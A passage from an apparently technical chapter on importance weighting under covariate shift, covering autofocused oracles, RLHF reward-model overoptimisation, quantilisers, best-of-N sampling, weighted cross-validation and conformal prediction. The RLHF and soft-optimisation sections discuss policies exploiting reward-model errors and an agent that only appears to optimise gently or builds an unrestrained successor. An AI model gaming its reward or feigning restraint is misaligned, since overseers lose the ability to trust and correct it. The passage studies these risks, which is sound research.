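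*Held-out losses* can still differ greatly between groups after a network has memorised its training set, so they can guide the weights when training losses no longer do. However, the held-out set can also contain wrong labels, and unpredictable outcomes are just as unpredictable there. If a group has ten held-out examples and a true accuracy of 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Repeatedly using the same examples to adjust the weights also makes them unsuitable for the final test.

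Held-out data are most useful for checking whether extra weight helps. One can train with a higher weight on the suspect group and see whether the group's held-out loss falls. If it doesn't, people should check a sample of the group's labels before raising the weight further. Another check is to train a separate model on that group alone, as in minimax regret. If this model does no better on the group, the high loss may be due to noise, or the group may be too small to train a good model.

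## Reweighting as use of the model moves the target region

All the methods so far assume the target region stays fixed. It moves when people use the model to choose inputs, as when a chemist trains a model on known materials and then searches for the recipe with the highest predicted strength. The search leads away from the training data, because a recipe better than all the known ones is usually unlike most of them. It also leads towards recipes the model overestimates, because an overestimate raises the predicted strength as much as a real improvement.

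Suppose a recipe has one adjustable quantity x, its true strength is 10 − (x − 1)², and the training inputs follow N(0, 1). An unweighted straight line fitted to plenty of this data is approximately 8 + 2x. The search draws candidates from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each round moves the distribution's centre uphill by a quarter of the fitted line's slope. We can either keep the original line throughout or refit it before each round, with importance weights for the current candidates. When the candidates are centred on m, the reweighted line has a slope of 2(1 − m).

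| Rounds | Centre, fixed line | Predicted average strength | True average strength | Centre, reweighted line | True average strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 8.75 | 0.5 | 8.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 0.75 | 8.94 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 0.94 | 9.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

With the fixed line, the predicted strength keeps rising while the true strength rises a little and then collapses. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. The reweighted line flattens as the candidates approach the true peak, so the search stops there and needs no measurements of new recipes. It helps that the peak is only one standard deviation from the average training recipe. At three standard deviations, the weights would leave almost no effective sample, as in the earlier Gaussian case.

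Reweighting corrects the shape of the model near the candidates, but a search also favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. If 100 candidates are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring candidate is overrated by about 2.5 on average. A model can therefore be right on average over all the candidates and still overrate the chosen one. The weighted loss is also no longer exactly unbiased, because the target distribution now depends on a model fitted to the same training data.

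### Autofocusing

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, turned this kind of refitting into a general method. They call the trained model an *oracle*, because it stands in for expensive measurements, and the distribution of candidates a *search model*. The aim is to find inputs whose property y falls in a desired set S, such as all temperatures above some threshold. The search raises the probability of success that the oracle predicts, averaged over the candidates, but what matters is the true probability. The *oracle gap* measures how far apart the two are:

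E_q[ |P(y ∈ S | x) − P_f(y ∈ S | x)| ],

where q is the search distribution, P the true probability and P_f the oracle's. If the gap is 0.1, the true average chance of success is within 0.1 of the predicted one.

Computing the gap would require measuring the candidates, so Fannjiang and Listgarten minimise an upper bound on it instead. For a single input, by Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of D differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability they give to any set. Averaging over the candidates shows that the oracle gap is at most √(ε/2) if the average KL divergence between the true outcomes and the oracle's predictions is at most ε. For example, an average divergence of 0.02 limits the gap to 0.1.

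The divergence has two parts, and the oracle affects only one of them, the average log-probability that it gives to the actual outcomes. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximum likelihood on the search distribution, and the importance-weighting identity turns this into weighted training on the existing data. The full procedure repeats five steps:

1. Draw candidates from the search model.
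2. Give more weight to candidates that the oracle rates more likely to succeed.
3. Refit the search model to the weighted candidates.
4. Compute the importance weight q(x)/p(x) of every training example, with the new search model as q.
5. Retrain the oracle with these weights.

Many existing search methods consist of the first three steps, so *autofocusing* only adds the last two. The weights are easier to compute than in most applications, because the analyst chose the search model and knows its density exactly, and so only has to estimate the source density p.

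Fannjiang and Listgarten describe the procedure as a game in which the search model's objective is to raise the predicted chance of success and the oracle's is to shrink the gap. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of models where changing only one cannot improve that model's objective. The candidates at an equilibrium may still be mediocre, because a gap of zero means only that the predictions for them are right. Fannjiang and Listgarten also do not know how to estimate the gap, so the bound explains the method but does not give users a value they can check.

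As the search moves away from the training data, the effective sample size falls. They suggest monitoring it and, when it gets too small, skipping the retraining or stopping the search. Another option is a *trust region*, a limit on how far the search may move from the training data. One of their search methods, Conditioning by Adaptive Sampling (CbAS), has such a limit built in. It aims for candidates distributed like the training inputs that the oracle expects to meet the goal. If a share P₀ of the training distribution meets the goal, the effective sample size is at least nP₀. With 17,015 examples and a share of 1%, this minimum is about 170.

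They first tried CbAS on a one-dimensional problem with training inputs centred on 3 and the maximum at 7. Autofocusing helped most when the training data contained a few points near the maximum. It made little difference when the data already covered the maximum, or were too far from it or too noisy to be informative. On average it helped at every setting, but in a few trials it did worse than a fixed oracle, sometimes because very unequal weights had made the autofocused oracle noisier.

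### The superconductor experiment

The larger test was a search for materials that superconduct at high temperatures. Nobody could measure the invented materials, so Fannjiang and Listgarten fitted a decision-tree model to 21,263 real superconductors and treated its predictions as the truth. They took the 17,015 materials below the 80th percentile of predicted temperature, fitted a normal distribution to them and drew 17,015 simulated training points from it. The oracle was a set of three neural networks. They ran each of six search methods with a fixed oracle and with autofocusing, which used weights flattened by an exponent of 0.2. For each run, they looked at the 20% of candidates that the oracle rated highest, in the round where its ratings were best. The table gives averages over ten trials.

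| Search method | Median true temperature (K), fixed → autofocused | Share of top candidates above the best training value (%) | Oracle's error on the candidates (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 → 76.4 | 0.11 → 3.78 | 17.2 → 12.9 |
| DbAS (similar, without the trust region) | 57.0 → 78.9 | 0.11 → 4.4 | 29.6 → 24.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 → 71.4 | 0.05 → 1.60 | 7.4 → 12.7 |
| Feedback (keeps some earlier candidates) | 49.2 → 64.2 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 17.5 → 11.1 |
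| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 → 67.0 | 0.00 → 1.69 | 148.3 → 29.4 |
| CMA-ES (an evolution strategy) | 42.1 → 50.2 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 27,493 → 9,500 |

The median rose with every method, but even the best one produced few candidates that beat the training data. With reward-weighted regression, the designs improved although the oracle's error rose from 7.4 to 12.7 K. These errors are for different candidates, because the two searches ended in different places. The initial oracles had errors of 6.95 to 7.40 K on held-out data from the training distribution, so an error of 7.4 K suggests that the search with the fixed oracle had hardly left that distribution. A low error on the candidates is therefore not evidence that the designs are good. With DbAS, the median rose by 22 K even though the correlation between the predicted and true order of the candidates was only 0.01, with or without autofocusing.

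An exponent of 0.2 is mild, since it corrects for only a fifth of a shift in the mean of a normal distribution. Full-strength weights also helped, but less. The median reached 73.2 K with CbAS. With CMA-ES it was 45.1 K, which was not significantly better than with the fixed oracle. Fannjiang and Listgarten think CMA-ES probably moves so far from the training data that the weights become very unequal.

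The training inputs and the search models were all normal distributions, which favoured the method by making the weights unusually easy to compute. The candidates were lists of 60 numbers, and nothing ensured that a material with those properties could exist. More importantly, the comparison with a fixed oracle does not isolate the effect of the weights. Retraining alone changes the network's errors somewhat each time, so the search can't keep moving towards the same overestimates. A comparison with an oracle retrained with equal weights in every round would separate the two effects.

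### Reward models and language models

Overoptimisation also occurs in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. Developers sample pairs of answers from a language model and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They train a *reward model* to give the preferred answers higher scores, and then train the language model, now called the *policy*, to produce answers that score highly. The policy's answers gradually become less like those that people compared. Their scores keep rising, but people's opinion of them stops improving or gets worse.

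Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) treat this as covariate shift with a misspecified model in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They model the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b as 1/(1 + exp(R(b) − R(a))), where R is the reward model's score, and train with the logistic loss. Because the model is misspecified, unweighted training would not generally find the best reward model for the current policy's answers, even with unlimited comparisons.

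If π₁ is the original policy and π the current one, the importance weight of a comparison between answers a and b to a prompt s is

w = π(a | s) π(b | s) / ( π₁(a | s) π₁(b | s) ).

The probabilities of the prompt and the human preference are the same under both policies, so they cancel. Language models compute the probabilities of answers directly, so nobody has to estimate the ratio. They also give every possible answer a positive probability, so the support condition holds. But the ratio is a product over every token in both answers and can become very large. If the current policy makes every token in two 50-token answers 10% more probable, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for the weighted reward model, but it grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

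The policy changes with every update, and retraining the reward model each time would be too expensive. They therefore retrain it after every 100,000 training samples, always on the original comparisons but with new weights. They also change the penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far. Ordinary RLHF maximises

R(s, a) − β KL(π ‖ π₁),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. After each retraining, they replace π₁ in the penalty by the latest policy, on the grounds that the reward model should now be accurate near that policy. They also restart the optimiser and the *value function*, which estimates how much reward to expect.

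In most of the experiments, a reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced human judges. It labelled the comparisons and later judged whether the policy's answers were better than reference answers. The table gives the policy's win rates in percent. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here with a reward model trained only once.

| Task and policy | PPO | Corrected, two rounds | Corrected, three rounds |
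|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (with GRPO, a related algorithm) | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the others are single runs. The improvement is large for summaries and small for chat. The improvement for summaries also appeared when the language model GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the large reward model as judge, with win rates of 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%. Three rounds took modestly more computing time than PPO, 653 minutes compared with 549.

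### How much the weights contributed

The method makes several changes at once, so Ackermann and colleagues also tested some of the changes separately, in single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with restarted optimiser and value function | 60.0 |
| PPO with the moved KL reference | 67.5 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7 |

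Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for two rounds of the full method and 12.1 for three. The 1.1-point difference from two rounds is well within the variation between runs. The 4.2-point difference from three rounds may be real, but it need not come from the weights, because the three-round version also trains new reward models. Weakening PPO's penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

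The weights were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues used a relative ratio, which limited every weight to 10, and then raised it to the power of 0.001. The largest possible weight was therefore 10^0.001, or 1.002. A comparison would need a ratio of about 10⁻³⁰¹ to get a weight of one half. For two answers of 106 tokens each, the limit in the chat task, the current policy would have to make each token about 26 times less probable on average. Most of the retraining was therefore probably close to unweighted retraining.

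Stronger weights made no clear difference. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% in single runs with two rounds, compared with 64.4% for PPO. An exponent of zero would be the most useful addition to this test, because it would retrain the reward model without weighting.

The evidence for the weights is better in a small two-dimensional problem, where the reward model was a network with only four hidden units. PPO soon stopped improving with the original reward model. With full-strength weights and retraining after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible one in three rounds. Importance weighting should work well here, because the reward model is badly misspecified and the weights depend on two numbers instead of hundreds of tokens. For language models, the results give more support to limiting each round of optimisation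 and then moving the reference than to importance weighting.

### Why a low training error is not enough

Such limits are necessary because a reward model can be very accurate on its training distribution and still lead to a bad policy. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a low training error rules out a bad policy. They measure a policy by its *normalised regret*, which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst.

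They show that if the training distribution gives every combination of situation and action some probability, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But the required error is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination. If that probability is one in a million and the regret must stay below 0.1, the guarantee requires an average error below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reward's range, even in the most favourable case. They also show that the bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

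For any fixed error, many training distributions are unsafe. Suppose everything a bad policy does has a total training probability below ε. A reward model could rate this behaviour above everything else, be right everywhere else, and still have an average error below ε. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data may contain many harmful answers with low rewards, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Mistakenly rewarding this style would barely raise a reward model's training error. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and their behaviour never overlaps, no training distribution is safe, because their probabilities add up to at most 1 and cannot all exceed ε.

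The KL penalty in RLHF does not remove the problem. Suppose the original policy gives a harmful answer a probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it exactly 1 higher than every other answer. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.05, the harmful answer has a probability of 99.8%. If its score were only 0.5 higher, its probability would be about 2%.

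These are worst-case results. The proofs show that a bad reward model with low training error exists, but not that training is likely to find it. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they do not know how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. They describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

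### Capping the density ratio

A direct limit on the density ratio gives a guarantee that a KL penalty does not. Let p be the base distribution, for instance the original policy's answers, and let e(x) be the size of the model's error at x. If the distribution q of inputs in use never exceeds 1/s times p, then by the importance-weighting identity

E_q[e(x)] = E_p[w(x) e(x)] ≤ E_p[e(x)] / s.

A *quantiliser* satisfies this condition by ranking the base distribution by predicted value and sampling at random from the top fraction s. If the average error is 0.02 and s is 0.1, the expected error is at most 0.2. Always choosing the option with the highest prediction has no such limit. In the last example, a quantiliser with s = 0.1 could raise the probability of the harmful answer from one in a million to at most one in 100,000.

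The inequality is the same one that limited the error in a subpopulation. The worst case matters more here, because selecting for high predictions also selects for overestimates.

A limit on the KL divergence is weaker because it restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio. A quantiliser with s = 0.1 has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from its base distribution. Suppose the model has an error of 1 on 2% of the inputs and no error on the rest. Under the quantiliser, the model can be wrong on at most 20% of the inputs in use. Another distribution with the same KL divergence could put nearly three-quarters of its probability on the 2% where the model is wrong.

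### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N sampling* uses a reward model without training the policy further. It draws N answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. An answer can only be returned if it is among the N draws, so its probability of being returned is at most N times its original probability. The density ratio is therefore at most N, and the reward model's expected error on the returned answer is at most N times its average error on the policy's answers.

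Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the result with that of a better policy one would like to match. They define *coverage* as the average squared density ratio between the better policy and the original one, with a low value meaning good coverage. This average is E_p[w²], which determines the effective sample size. If it equals C and the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε, no method can guarantee an average reward closer than about ¼ε√C to the better policy's.

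Ignoring constants and logarithms, their guarantee for best-of-N has two terms. The first, C/N, reflects the chance of not drawing a good enough answer, and the second, ε√N, reflects the reward model's errors. Raising N reduces the first but increases the second. Even with the best N, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), so making the reward model 1,000 times as accurate improves the guarantee only 100-fold. Huang and colleagues also constructed problems where best-of-N does this badly.

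Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the squared density ratio. Each answer's probability is multiplied by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, or by zero if the score is below the threshold. The ratio therefore grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, it stays at around 10 or below, whereas under a KL penalty of the same strength it can reach exp(10), about 22,000. The method matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant, and that guarantee does not weaken as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

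Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by changing the measure of success. They argue that average reward means little when people can only compare answers, so they use the win rate against the original policy instead. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks pairs of the original policy's answers. Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This does not contradict the earlier examples, which rely on rare answers with very high true rewards. Such answers can change the average reward a lot but hardly affect the win rate.

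Too large an N still lowers the win rate. Sriraman and Block therefore suggest returning a random answer from the top N/M instead of the single best. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, this means picking at random from the 100 highest-scoring answers. As N grows, the method approaches a quantiliser with s = 1/M, which samples from the top 1/M of the original distribution. The error term is then proportional to M, regardless of N. The user still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain more popular where a growing N is not a concern.

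### Setting the limit from the measured error

The best fraction s depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the predicted values in the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the average error is 0.02. The top fraction s has an average prediction of 1 − s/2 and an expected error of at most 0.02/s, so its true average value is at least

1 − s/2 − 0.02/s.

This guarantee is 0.48 for s = 1, 0.80 for s = 0.2 and 0.75 for s = 0.1. For s = 0.02 it is slightly below zero and therefore useless. The best choice is s = √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. A more accurate model makes stronger optimisation worthwhile: if the average error were 0.005, the best choice would be s = 0.1, with a guarantee of 0.90.

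Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes using this principle to limit AI agents whose goals only approximate what people want. Held-out outcomes that people have rated would give an upper limit on the approximation's average error, and this limit would determine how strongly the agent may optimise. Gillen credits Jessica Taylor with a similar proof eight years earlier. Taylor's version limits the average size of the error, and a quantiliser is then always the best choice. Gillen's version limits the average negative log-probability that the agent's uncertain estimate gives to the true value. The best distribution then sometimes excludes the highest-scoring options as well as the low-scoring ones, because the estimates for the highest-scoring options are too uncertain.

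Gillen acknowledges several problems. People can only rate outcomes they can evaluate, and a limit on the average error gives no useful information about situations with zero probability in the rated data. The agent also becomes less capable, perhaps much less, until people can specify their goals much more accurately. An agent that optimises gently might build a successor that doesn't, and a model fine-tuned to optimise gently might only appear to do so.

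In the comments, one reader pointed out that nearly every way of restraining an optimiser is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the proof alone does not favour this one. The remaining question is which worst case resembles the errors that occur in practice. Another reader expected that people would be constantly tempted to let the agent optimise slightly more, because each small step does little harm and they would notice only after they had gone too far. Gillen replied that a limit calculated from measured error should be a little harder to relax than one set by hand.

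The guarantee is also easy to lose when an agent makes many decisions. If a plan has ten independent steps and the agent draws each from the top tenth of the options, the density ratio for the whole plan can reach 10¹⁰. Gillen would apply the limit to the whole plan and sample each step given the earlier ones, but this requires knowing how probable complete plans are. The ratio can also multiply when the reference policy is moved repeatedly. If every round allows a density ratio of up to 10, three rounds allow up to 1,000 relative to the answers that people originally compared. Having people compare the latest policy's answers would provide a new base distribution and reset the ratio to 1.

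## Measuring the error in the target region before use

Before relying on a weighted model, users need an estimate of its error in the target region. Most of the labelled data come from the source distribution, so the easier option is to reweight held-out source examples, as in training. The alternative is to label some target cases, which takes more work but requires far fewer assumptions.

### Why ordinary cross-validation picks the wrong model

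*Cross-validation* splits the training data into k parts and trains k models, each with one part left out. People use the average loss on the left-out parts to choose settings such as the exponent on the weights. But this average estimates the source risk, the error on new cases from the source distribution, because the left-out examples come from that distribution too.

In the earlier line-fitting example with a target region from 0.8 to 1, the unweighted line has a mean squared error of 0.0056 over the whole interval, and the line fitted to the region has 0.116. Ordinary cross-validation therefore selects the unweighted line, although that line's error in the target region is about 900 times larger. With plenty of data, ordinary cross-validation will always select an exponent near zero, because the unweighted fit minimises source error.

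Even with only one candidate model, the source error can be misleading. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) gives a simulated example in which outcomes are harder to predict for the inputs that are more common in the target population. The mean squared error was 0.47 in the source population and 0.74 in the target.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

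Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying each left-out loss by its importance weight. When each part is a single example, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(xⱼ) ℓ(f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ),

where f₋ⱼ is the model trained without example j. Because f₋ⱼ does not depend on that example, we can treat it as a fixed model and apply the importance-weighting identity. The expected value of each term is then the target risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. This makes the estimate *almost unbiased*: it is right on average for a training set with one example fewer. With ten parts, the models train on 90% of the data, so the bias may be larger. The proof works for any loss and any training method, but it requires correct weights, covariate shift and a source distribution that covers the target.

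In their regression test, they fitted a straight line to a curve using 150 noisy examples. The training inputs were centred on 1 and the target inputs on 2, which left an effective sample size of only about 10. They chose the exponent from values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. A second test used a classifier and 500 examples.

| Exponent chosen by | Squared error on the target, regression | Error rate on the target, classification |
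|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 | 13.2% |
| Weighted cross-validation | 0.077 | 10.8% |
| The true target error | 0.069 | 9.0% |

Noise accounts for 0.0625 of each regression error, so weighted cross-validation removed nearly all of the avoidable error there.

The gains on real data were much smaller. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller used 14 sets of brain recordings to predict which of two movements a person intended, with training and test data from different sessions. Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three sets and was never worse, but the largest difference was 1.3 percentage points, which is one or two of the 112 test cases. It did better than no weighting at all on five sets and worse on one.

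### When a few large weights decide the result

An importance-weighted estimate of target risk can be right on average and still be too low in most samples. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on a group that makes up 0.5% of the source and 20% of the target, and a loss of 0 on everyone else. The group's weight is 40 and the true target risk is 0.2. In 61% of samples of 100 held-out source cases, nobody from the group appears and the estimated risk is 0. The estimate is 0.4 if the sample contains one person from the group and 0.8 if it contains two.

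Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, found the same pattern with normal distributions whose standard deviations were 0.75 for the source and 1 for the target. Across 10,000 simulated datasets with the smallest validation sets, the risk estimate was too low twice as often as it was too high. This imbalance had almost no effect on the choice of regularisation once there were 32 validation examples, though they expect problems with more input variables to need more examples. If the source is wider than the target, most samples overestimate the risk instead.

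### A control variate

We know that importance weights average 1 under the source distribution. If they average 0.87 in a particular sample, that sample contains too few heavily weighted cases, and this gives us some idea of how far off the weighted loss is. A *control variate* is a quantity with a known average that statisticians use for such corrections. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2019), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias*, use the weights themselves:

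(1/n) Σ [ wᵢℓᵢ − β(wᵢ − 1) ].

The correction has mean zero for any fixed β, so it introduces no bias. The variance is smallest when β is the covariance of wℓ and w divided by the variance of w, which is the slope from regressing the weighted losses on the weights. This choice multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between wℓ and w, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance. Estimating β from the same data introduces a small bias, which shrinks like 1/n.

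In the hospital sample with 93 younger patients (weight 5/9) and only 7 older patients (weight 5), model B has average losses of 0.20 for the younger group and 0.30 for the older, so its true target risk is 0.25. The plain weighted estimate is 0.208. If every patient's loss equals the group average, β is 0.3125 and the correction adds 0.3125 × 0.133 = 0.042, which gives exactly 0.25. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead would give 0.240. Real losses vary within each group, and the error from that variation remains after the correction.

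Kouw and colleagues used both estimates to choose a regularisation penalty in 100,000 simulated datasets of 50 examples each. On average, the control variate made almost no difference. But in the tenth of datasets with the most variable weights, only the models chosen with the plain estimate were clearly worse. On weather records used to predict ozone days, the control variate helped on average too. It can't make up for missing data. As the source distribution gets narrower, the variance of the corrected estimate still grows without limit, though more slowly than that of the plain estimate.

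*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines a control variate with weights computed from a network's learned features, where source and target usually overlap more than in the raw inputs. The paper describes this estimate as unbiased too, but that holds only if cases with the same features have the same expected loss in source and target. Covariate shift in the inputs does not guarantee this, because a network could make the two samples look alike by discarding information that matters for the outcome.

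### Using the same wrong weights twice

Validation cannot reveal an error in the weights if it uses the same weights as training. Suppose half of the receiving hospital's patients are 40 or over, but a heavily regularised classifier produces weights of 0.89 for patients under 40 and 2 for the rest. Those weights are correct for a hospital where only 20% of patients are 40 or over, so validation with them estimates the model's error for that mix of patients instead of the receiving hospital's.

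| | Risk with the wrong weights | True risk in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Training selects model A, and cross-validation with these weights supports that choice. The earlier check on weighted averages would reveal this mistake, because older patients make up 20% of the weighted data but 50% of the target sample. However, that check can miss other mistakes. Estimating the weights again by another method can help, but both estimates will be wrong if the sample of target inputs is unrepresentative.

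Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, add a second source of information, a model h(x) that predicts the loss from the input. Their *doubly robust* estimate is

(average of h(x) over target inputs) + (average of w(x)[ℓ − h(x)] over held-out source examples).

An estimate that combines the weights with a loss model is right in large samples if either one is correct. For model A, it is 0.35 with a correct loss model and the wrong weights, and also with the correct weights and a loss model that predicts 0.15 for everyone. If both are wrong, the estimate is 0.20 again. The method still assumes covariate shift, so it would not detect a difference in outcomes between older patients at the new hospital and older patients at the old one.

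### What a labelled target sample can establish

A random sample of labelled target cases needs no weights, and it reflects any change in the relation between input and output. It can also be smaller than a weighted source sample. With the hospital weights, 300 target cases are as informative as about 830 source cases. If the mean of a normally distributed input moves by two standard deviations, they are as informative as about 16,000.

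Suppose we define in advance what counts as a failure, and find none in 300 random cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.00994, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With no failures in n cases, this upper limit is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

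The limit is much weaker for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the target population has about 15 of the 300 cases, and if none of those 15 fails, we can conclude only that the group's failure rate is below 18%. If such a group matters, it needs a larger sample of its own.

The result also puts no limit on the largest error. A model that is off by a huge amount on 0.5% of inputs has a 22% chance of showing no failures in 300 cases. As before, limiting the largest error requires an assumption about how quickly the error changes from one input to the next. The error of the weighted line 1.8x − 0.807, for example, changes by at most 0.2 per unit of x within the target region. If every input there is within 0.003 of a labelled case and the outcomes have no noise, the largest error can exceed the largest measured one by at most 0.0006. This approach works well with one input variable but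 poorly with many. Splitting each of ten input variables into a low and a high half gives 1,024 combinations, and 300 cases leave at least 724 of them empty.

### Prediction intervals under covariate shift

A user may also want a range for each prediction. *Conformal prediction* computes one from the model's absolute errors on held-out *calibration* examples. For a 90% interval, it finds a threshold that about 90% of these errors do not exceed, then extends the interval by that amount on either side of each new prediction. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the interval contains the outcome with probability at least 90%, however inaccurate the model is, though an inaccurate model will have wide intervals.

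*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended conformal prediction to covariate shift by weighting the calibration errors. The new case also gets a weight, w(x), and its unknown error is treated as infinite. The threshold is the smallest error for which the calibration examples with errors no larger than it hold at least 90% of the total weight. On measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with an artificial shift, unweighted 90% intervals contained only 82.2% of outcomes. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The weighted results varied more between random splits of the data than results without a shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

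*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the interval is infinite exactly when the calibration examples together hold less than the required share of the total weight. For a 95% interval, this happens when the new case's weight exceeds 1/19 of the sum of the calibration weights. For example, a hospital might predict the cost of treatment using 100 calibration patients, where each older patient has weight 5. If 90 of the patients are younger and 10 are older, the weights add up to 100 and the limit is 5.26, so a new older patient gets a finite interval. If 93 are younger and 7 are older, the limit falls to 4.56 and every new older patient gets an infinite interval.

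Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, show how often this happens. They tested 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, first with targets that overlapped the training data and then with targets that were mostly beyond it or under changed conditions. The table shows some of their results for weighted conformal prediction.

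| Dataset and target | Effective sample size | Infinite intervals | Outcomes inside the finite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant, overlapping | 172 | 0% | 97% |
| Concrete, overlapping | 38 | 26% | 95% |
| Building energy, overlapping | 12 | 54% | 94% |
| Yacht hulls, overlapping | 7 | 76% | 90% |
| Ship turbines, higher speeds | 86 | 100% | – |
| Concrete, older than in training | 60 | 97% | 67% |
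| Air-quality sensor, first winter | 33 | 68% | 95% |

For overlapping targets, a small effective sample size was the main cause of infinite intervals. Using the exact weights did not help, as 28% of intervals were infinite on average, compared with 26% for estimated weights. For targets beyond the training data, the effective sample size was no longer a good guide to whether intervals would be infinite, because it describes only the calibration examples and does not include the weight of the new case. It was 86 for the ship turbines, yet every interval was infinite. An infinite interval is an appropriate warning for such targets. The other 11 methods always gave finite intervals, which contained only 40% to 75% of outcomes on average for the harder targets. Choosing settings on source data did not help either, because improvements in source validation had almost no correlation (0.04) with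 improvements on these targets.

Even when the intervals are finite, the guarantee holds only on average over the target population. For most methods in the benchmark, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 percentage points below the method's average, even when the target overlapped the training data. The guarantee also requires the true weights. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) proves a bound for weights estimated by kernel mean matching, with one term for the remaining mismatch and another that shrinks like one over the square root of the effective sample size. With an effective sample size of 360, the second term alone allows an error of 33 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the bound is too loose to certify a model. The paper also suggests making predictions only for target inputs that the calibration data support.

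The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, but a user has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) points out that even without a shift, intervals from about half of all large calibration samples cover too few outcomes. Setting a higher target coverage corrects this with a confidence the user chooses. For 95% intervals, 95% confidence and weights of up to 4, the simpler of two bounds requires at least 9,600 calibration examples to give a finite threshold, and the sharper one requires 1,100. A few large weights need not be a serious problem, though. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that the error in coverage shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size exactly when the average squared weight is finite, however large the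 largest weight is.

### A worked acceptance report

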